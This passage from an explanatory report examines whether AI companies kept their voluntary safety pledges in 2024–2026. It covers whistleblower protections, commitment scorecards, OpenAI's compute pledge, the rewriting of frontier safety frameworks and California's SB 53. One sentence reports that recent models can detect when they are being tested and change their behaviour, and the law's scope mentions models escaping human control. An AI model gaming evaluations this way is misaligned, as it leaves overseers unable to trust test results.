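Employees may notice a broken promise long before a board or regulator does. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

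One reason they asked was a Vox report in May that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI then dropped those terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had left OpenAI, told The Markup that he had witnessed a breach of internal safety rules in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He doubted that a company would follow its own procedures when a lot of money was at stake.

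OpenAI replied that its policy already protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies. Anthropic raised the more substantial objection, confidentiality, in its July letter on SB 1047. It supported whistleblower protection in principle but warned that broad wording could let people leak trade secrets over matters with little connection to catastrophic risk. It wanted to protect only reports of false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. That would cover many broken promises, but not an employee's concern that the plan itself is too weak. Kokotajlo accepted that worried employees would sometimes be wrong, so he wanted independent experts to assess their concerns.

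SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported a dangerous model to the state, even if its developer had broken no law, but Newsom vetoed the bill. The conflict between confidentiality and warning outsiders arose again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said the dismissals were over their handling of sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

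## 2024 to 2026: whether the promises were kept

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what AI companies publish to judge whether they kept their promises. By the end of 2024, the largest developers could document most of what they had promised the White House, while nearly all the other signatories could document half or less. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 had published a safety framework by December 2025. It is much harder to find out whether signing changed how any of these companies behaved.

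### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. They split the commitment on red-teaming into three indicators: whether the company tests its own models, whether outside experts also test them, and whether the tests cover all the dangers listed in the text. The team then used an AI search tool, among other methods, to collect blog posts, technical reports and policies that each of the 16 signatories had published by December 31, 2024. They did not count news reports or leaks.

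Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 percent), and the whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 percent. The detailed scores in the longer version of the paper by Wang and colleagues show where its points came from:

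| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI's points | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 5 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 55% |
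| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** | **53%** |

Anthropic scored 80.0 percent, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. These five companies and OpenAI were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, but it had signed the commitments only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

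Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting makes up 7 of the 30 points and rewards for outsiders only 2, because the passage on public reporting contained more phrases that could be turned into indicators. If each commitment counted equally, OpenAI would rise to 85 percent, the average company would fall to 49 percent, and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place. The same six companies would still lead and Apple would still be last, so the weighting does not matter much.

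Wang and colleagues give the overall average as 54 percent in the abstract of the version of their paper published in October 2025, 53.3 percent in that version's results, and 52 percent in the abstract on the journal's web page. The best figure to use is 53.3 percent, because it matches the detailed scores, which add up to 256 points out of 480.

The result for model weights is less certain. The published abstract gives an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero, but the results section gives an average of 22.9 percent. Palantir's score seems to explain the difference. The company received all three points in the detailed scores, and the average drops to 17 percent if it gets none. With either figure, companies offered less public evidence for this commitment than for any other.

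All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list.

### What the scores can miss

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't mean the company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Amazon scored zero for detecting insider threats because Wang and colleagues found no evidence specific to its Nova models, although it runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses and very probably watches for dishonest employees. Adobe said its staff had red-teamed its Firefly image generator,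 but it got no point because it didn't make clear which risks they had looked at.

Other companies could probably have disclosed more about their security without much danger, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for model weights. Companies can still have good reasons for keeping quiet about security, because a detailed description of their defences would help a thief.

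The method can also score companies too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but many of them had nothing to watermark because they had no model that produced sound or pictures. Inflection, for example, earned 4 of its 11 points this way. Without the watermarking indicators, its score would fall from 37 percent to 27 percent (7 points out of 26). Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, although the researchers could not tell whether members used it to share information about risks.

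Even an honest and detailed document may describe poor work. A developer can earn the point for reporting safety tests even if the tests were too easy to reveal a problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A company could then publish everything it knew and still give a false impression.

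Companies tended to judge themselves more favourably than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, without saying that they covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that listed all its commitments and what it had done about each. Anthropic later removed the White House commitments from that page.

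### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 is easier to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version includes finished frameworks from ten signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. All ten had published by the end of the summit's first day. xAI had published a draft, which it promised to finish within three months but took about six to complete.

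Ten of the 20 signatories met the deadline, or 11 if the draft counts. Nvidia published later, and by December 2025 the total had reached 12, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In a later version of the list, METR names six signatories as still missing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on a user's device. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

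Having a framework is also less than the companies promised, since it had to include risk thresholds and a commitment to halt. METR recorded which of these elements each document contained:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
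| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

Only six companies, or 30 percent of the signatories, had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's framework dealt with harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are real problems but far from the catastrophes the summit had discussed. METR counted what the documents contained and did not judge whether the thresholds were sensible. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since.

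The companies without a framework suffered no formal penalty.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes an index twice a year that grades companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The latest edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not.

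Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They marked against an absolute standard, so every company could in principle have received an A. They could also decide for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, and then averaged the six areas, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. The Future of Life Institute reported these results:

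| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
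| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Since the previous edition, OpenAI had fallen from a C+ to a C and Meta had risen from a D to a D+. Small differences mean little. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and Z.ai beat Alibaba by 0.01.

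Only one of the index's 37 indicators directly concerns the Seoul commitments. Most of the others grade a company's current practice, whether or not it made a promise on the subject. The section on current harms depends less on what companies say about themselves, because it includes safety tests that outside researchers ran on the models. In that section, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- without having published a framework, while Meta and xAI, which had published them, got a D- and an F. These grades don't show which models are safest, because the section also covers military contracts, privacy and serious incidents. They suggest, however, that publishing a framework does not reliably indicate how a company behaves in other areas.

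The Future of Life Institute also examined how companies treat employees who report problems, scoring their policies from 0 to 10 on 29 features. It gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks for protecting staff who report a breach of a safety framework. No company scored any points for checking, after an investigation, that the person who complained had not suffered for it. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, so some of its marks are based on what it told the institute. Meta's written policy looked reasonable, but the institute said Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

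Readers cannot recalculate the grades, because each expert used private weights and the individual marks are confidential. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also campaigns on AI risk. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

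Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. It also argued that open models act as a check on a few companies deciding in secret what is safe. The first point is a fair complaint about any test that assumes the developer controls how people use a model, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the full framework it promised in Seoul. If anything, testing before release matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot take it back.

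### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over the next four years. Few AI companies have promised to give up this much, since chips used for safety research can't be used to train or run products at the same time.

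Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

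That summer, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it had always meant the 20 percent to cover safety work across the whole company. Altman repeated this on social media in August, saying that OpenAI was committed to giving safety efforts at least 20 percent of its computing resources.

The original announcement gives this reading some support, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to solving the problem. But it also described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If the 20 percent covers all safety work, OpenAI can count work it would have had to do anyway to sell ChatGPT, and the pledge could require very little beyond that.

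The amount was also unclear. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge would be worth 20,000 chips. That would be only 2 percent of the total if the company had a million chips by 2027. The announcement also did not say how soon the researchers would get the chips, so OpenAI could have given the team very few in the first year and planned to provide the rest later. Altman's version left out the words "secured to date", which might make it a larger promise than the original, although for a much broader purpose.

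Judging by the reports, OpenAI probably did not keep the pledge as the team understood it. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that the company broke the pledge as it now interprets it, because they would need to know how it divides its computing power and what it counts as safety work. The pledge also covers four years, which do not end until July 2027.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

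Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within a week had made it available to free users of its Gemini app. It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

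A six-page model card came out on April 16, 22 days after the release. It left out the results of the tests for severe dangers that Google's safety framework describes, which Google published later. In August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers.

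Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" is a weak defence, because the White House commitments promise a report on each significant new model that a company releases to the public, with no exception for experiments. Google had advertised it as better than rival models, so the commitments covered it on any reading. But they don't say when the report must appear, so a company that publishes one three weeks after release has arguably kept its word, even though people who wanted to know about the dangers before using the model could not find out.

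OpenAI avoided the same duty in another way. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would not publish a separate safety report because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been a reasonable judgment about the model's dangers, but the company made it alone.

### Whether the pledges changed anything

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. In March 2023 OpenAI published a long report on the risks of GPT-4, which more than 50 outside experts had helped to test. The White House commitments, which included outside testing and public reports, came four months later. OpenAI's points in those categories are therefore weak evidence that the commitments influenced the company.

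The same problem affects comparisons between signatories. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better. The gap does not show how much signing changed either group's practices. If, hypothetically, the first group would have scored 60 percent before signing and the second 36 percent, each improved by about nine points, and almost all of the gap existed before they signed. Even the nine points might have had another cause, such as customers asking for more information.

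Wang and colleagues did not try to measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. They wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence of how well voluntary or mandatory AI rules worked, because most were very new. They suggested that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they had done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. Such reports would help, though companies have a reason to credit their pledges for things they would have done without them.

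The best sign that the Seoul commitments had an effect is when companies published the frameworks they had promised. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in the eight days before the Paris summit opened. The deadline and the prospect of embarrassment in Paris very probably made them publish when they did. They might have written something similar eventually, because the European Union was drafting a code of practice that asked for much the same thing, but the code does not explain why all five published at almost the same time.

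This evidence concerns publishing, which takes little effort, and does not show that any of the five tested a model more carefully or held one back. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from it. The institute also found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek, the other two Chinese developers in its AI Safety Index, which had not signed. It thought Chinese regulation explained most of the three developers' safety grades.

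OpenAI's pledge of computing power is a harder test, because keeping it would have taken chips away from products. The evidence suggests that the team did not get the resources it expected from the pledge, though this is only one case and most of Fortune's sources were anonymous.

Public scoring may put some pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and noted that more than half of them now take part. He has an interest in believing this, since his institute runs the survey. But according to the same index, its four highest-ranked companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, so any pressure from the grades was not enough to prevent that.

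King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's programme because federal law made factories report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined. A comparable study of AI companies would need similar figures from signatories and non-signatories, going back to before the pledges. A good start would be the number of days outside testers had with each model before its release. Even with such figures, researchers could probably detect only a large effect, because there are only 16 or 20 signatories and few similar companies that stayed out.

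## 2025 and 2026: how companies rewrote their own safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer promises to take certain precautions or halt if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the Seoul commitments. All three have since rewritten their frameworks and weakened or qualified their promises to halt.

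### From threshold to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Models at the High threshold need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

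In August 2026 OpenAI thought its model Astra might have reached this threshold, and it paused some of the work. On September 1 it concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold. In November, Mehraj reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI had released another Critical model to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI made each of these judgments itself, and the threshold affected how it handled the models but didn't stop it from releasing them.

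### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated each model low, medium, high or critical after taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower. The company revised the framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

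This change is smaller than it sounds, because a model with dangerous abilities could already score medium under the old system if its safeguards were strong enough. The new thresholds are based on what a model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release.

Dropping persuasion from the list of dangers OpenAI tests for probably mattered more. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already scored medium for persuasion, one level below the score that would have blocked a release. OpenAI said it would instead restrict political uses in its terms of service and watch for violations. Its new framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to requiring all five in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

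The revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than that developer's.

OpenAI's reason for the clause was that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone, so strict safeguards at OpenAI achieve less. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to a company that may not care about safety. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50 percent, the clause would let OpenAI drop to 51 percent, because its safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's, provided it judged that the overall danger would barely change. If every developer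 had such a clause, the others could all end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

An internal group of experts reviews changes to OpenAI's framework and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them, with a board committee overseeing both. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same day as the new text, gave two reasons for the update, a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance for staff. One critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version more sensibly organised but a weak commitment, because the sections on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

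*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (The Free Press Journal) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again because, the company said, its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing the risks the framework covers. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) recounts that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". As of December 2026, the April 2025 version is still in force.

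### Google's changes

In its first framework, Google DeepMind made a fairly firm promise about what it would do if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. It "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take extra steps to ensure that no model crossed a threshold unprotected (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). In the next version, from February 2025, the response "may involve" putting work on hold.

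In the February version, summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google also said that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether its rivals did. It described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and gave a reason similar to OpenAI's, that society is protected only if all the relevant developers take similar precautions. Google's clause is looser because it has none of OpenAI's conditions, such as a public announcement.

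Later revisions added protections. In September 2025, Google published the third version of its safety framework, which included a new threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped testing for persuasion. Announcing it the same day, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said the revision drew on work with outside experts, but they did not say who had approved it.

Google published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. It raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk called the framework an improvement overall, but found its new governance section thin and said that Google still relied on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

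### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy grouped its precautions into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards.

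Anthropic also revised smaller promises. It had promised to test its models every three months, and later disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because short deadlines had led to rushed tests. It also stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between its models and the thresholds, because its tests could not measure one reliably. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

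The revision of May 14, 2025, is harder to attribute to learning. Anthropic's third safety level required it to protect models from theft, and the company now excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to defend against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. Anthropic said that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but a company that could not meet the old standard in time for a launch would have made the same change.

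On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its new text separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says of the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix to the version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out when it still promises to delay a model:

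| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
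| A rival is close and careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row covers the case in which Anthropic would lose the most business by pausing. The first two promises also require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, so they do not apply when there is doubt. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

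Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected, US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

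The new policy also added some duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted report on models above the highest threshold. Since April, the Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewer and request extra reviews. An outsider must also check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but like the certificates in the chemical industry, this check doesn't cover results.

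Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto over the text. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to publish changes before they took effect. Under the current policy, it may publish them the day they take effect, as it did with the February rewrite. It has revised the policy four times since February, most recently on July 8, and published a list of changes each time.

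### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic's highest threshold concerns AI that takes over AI research. The company considers it crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, a combined gain of 9 times, then double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a single year.

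Anthropic has rewritten this definition several times. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, it said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its AI could do the work of a junior researcher, which was a lower threshold. The new policy left that threshold out. In April Anthropic specified that the speed of AI progress had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. For instance, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools but the tools kept it steady, that would not count. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and in such a case progress might just continue at the same rate.

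Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private information about this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and points out that both statements can be true.

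Crossing the threshold triggered the outside reviews and the promises about competitors, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and would have required stronger safeguards before Anthropic could continue. By its own account, Anthropic might not have been able to put the strongest ones in place alone. So less than nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic reached the kind of situation the promise was meant for.

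At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nonetheless postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. The delay is substantial because, as Amodei noted, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

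### Whether flexible promises bind anyone

The companies' argument that the risks are poorly understood is strongest for biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in the meantime as a precaution.

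This is a good reason to rewrite tests and thresholds, and it probably explains most of Anthropic's changes in 2024. But a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has, if anything, more reason to wait, so the same argument does not support removing a commitment to halt.

The companies therefore justify rewriting the promise to pause mainly by pointing to competition. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he wants the industry to slow down. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, but it says governments have since been slower to act than it had hoped.

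A promise that depends on what rivals do can be useful. In the earlier example, Alder and Birch each gained by releasing early, whatever the other did. Suppose Alder promises to wait for exactly as long as Birch does, and can respond at once if Birch releases. Birch can no longer take $400 million from Alder by releasing first, because Alder would release too and each would lose $100 million. Birch therefore does better to wait. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and AI companies now keep much of their testing and training secret. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, published by People Matters, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards and shared measures of AI ability. These could make such promises easier to check.

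Critics answer that the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He thinks people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions, and he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it followed its own rules. That supports the critics' larger point, since the rules let the company remove the promise before having to keep it.

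The timing of the revisions supports the critics in the most important cases. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before a launch and dropped its promise to pause in the same year it crossed its highest threshold. OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion when its models were one level short of the limit. The timing doesn't prove a motive, because a company also learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it. Some revisions strengthened the frameworks. Google added a danger to its list and raised its security standard, and Anthropic gave its Trust more power over outside reviews.

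Softer targets have also led to some work. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around the company's biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But the company gave up far less to meet the goal than it would by holding back a model.

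In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he doubted Anthropic partly because it had dropped its promise to pause. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by citing decisions that had lost the company money or time, such as refusing to sell to companies based in China and delaying a model called Mythos. These decisions and the delay to its next model are better evidence of the company's intentions than its policy is, but Anthropic is still free to decide when it has waited long enough.

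Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework to satisfy the law, and that it contained nothing binding on models Anthropic uses only in-house. OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties in May 2026 and said that its main framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies can therefore keep their more ambitious promises in a voluntary document and put narrower ones in the one they write for regulators.

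## 2025 and 2026: laws that make published promises enforceable

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote those narrower documents because some safety promises are now legally binding. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027. In each state the developer still writes its own safety framework but must publish and follow it, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't.

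### From promise to legal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses only in-house. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

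Enforcing published promises is a limited form of co-regulation, because no official can reject a weak framework. Suppose Alder, a hypothetical developer, promises in its framework to have every new model tested by outsiders for eight weeks before release. California could then fine it for releasing one after six weeks. If Alder promises only to consider outside testing, it can release a model as soon as it has considered it.

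The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The law does not cover promises about bias, privacy or protecting children.

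Under SB 53, a company may still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let a company relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version and publish its justification up to a month later. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not require the company to keep it.

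SB 53 is firmer about false statements. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This applies to interviews and blog posts as well as to the framework. A company that puts its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document can break them without breaching SB 53, but it may not lie about breaking them.

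The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. Large developers must include their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release, which would now be too late for any model the law covers. Calling the release experimental would probably not exempt it, because the law exempts only sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

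### How the three state laws differ

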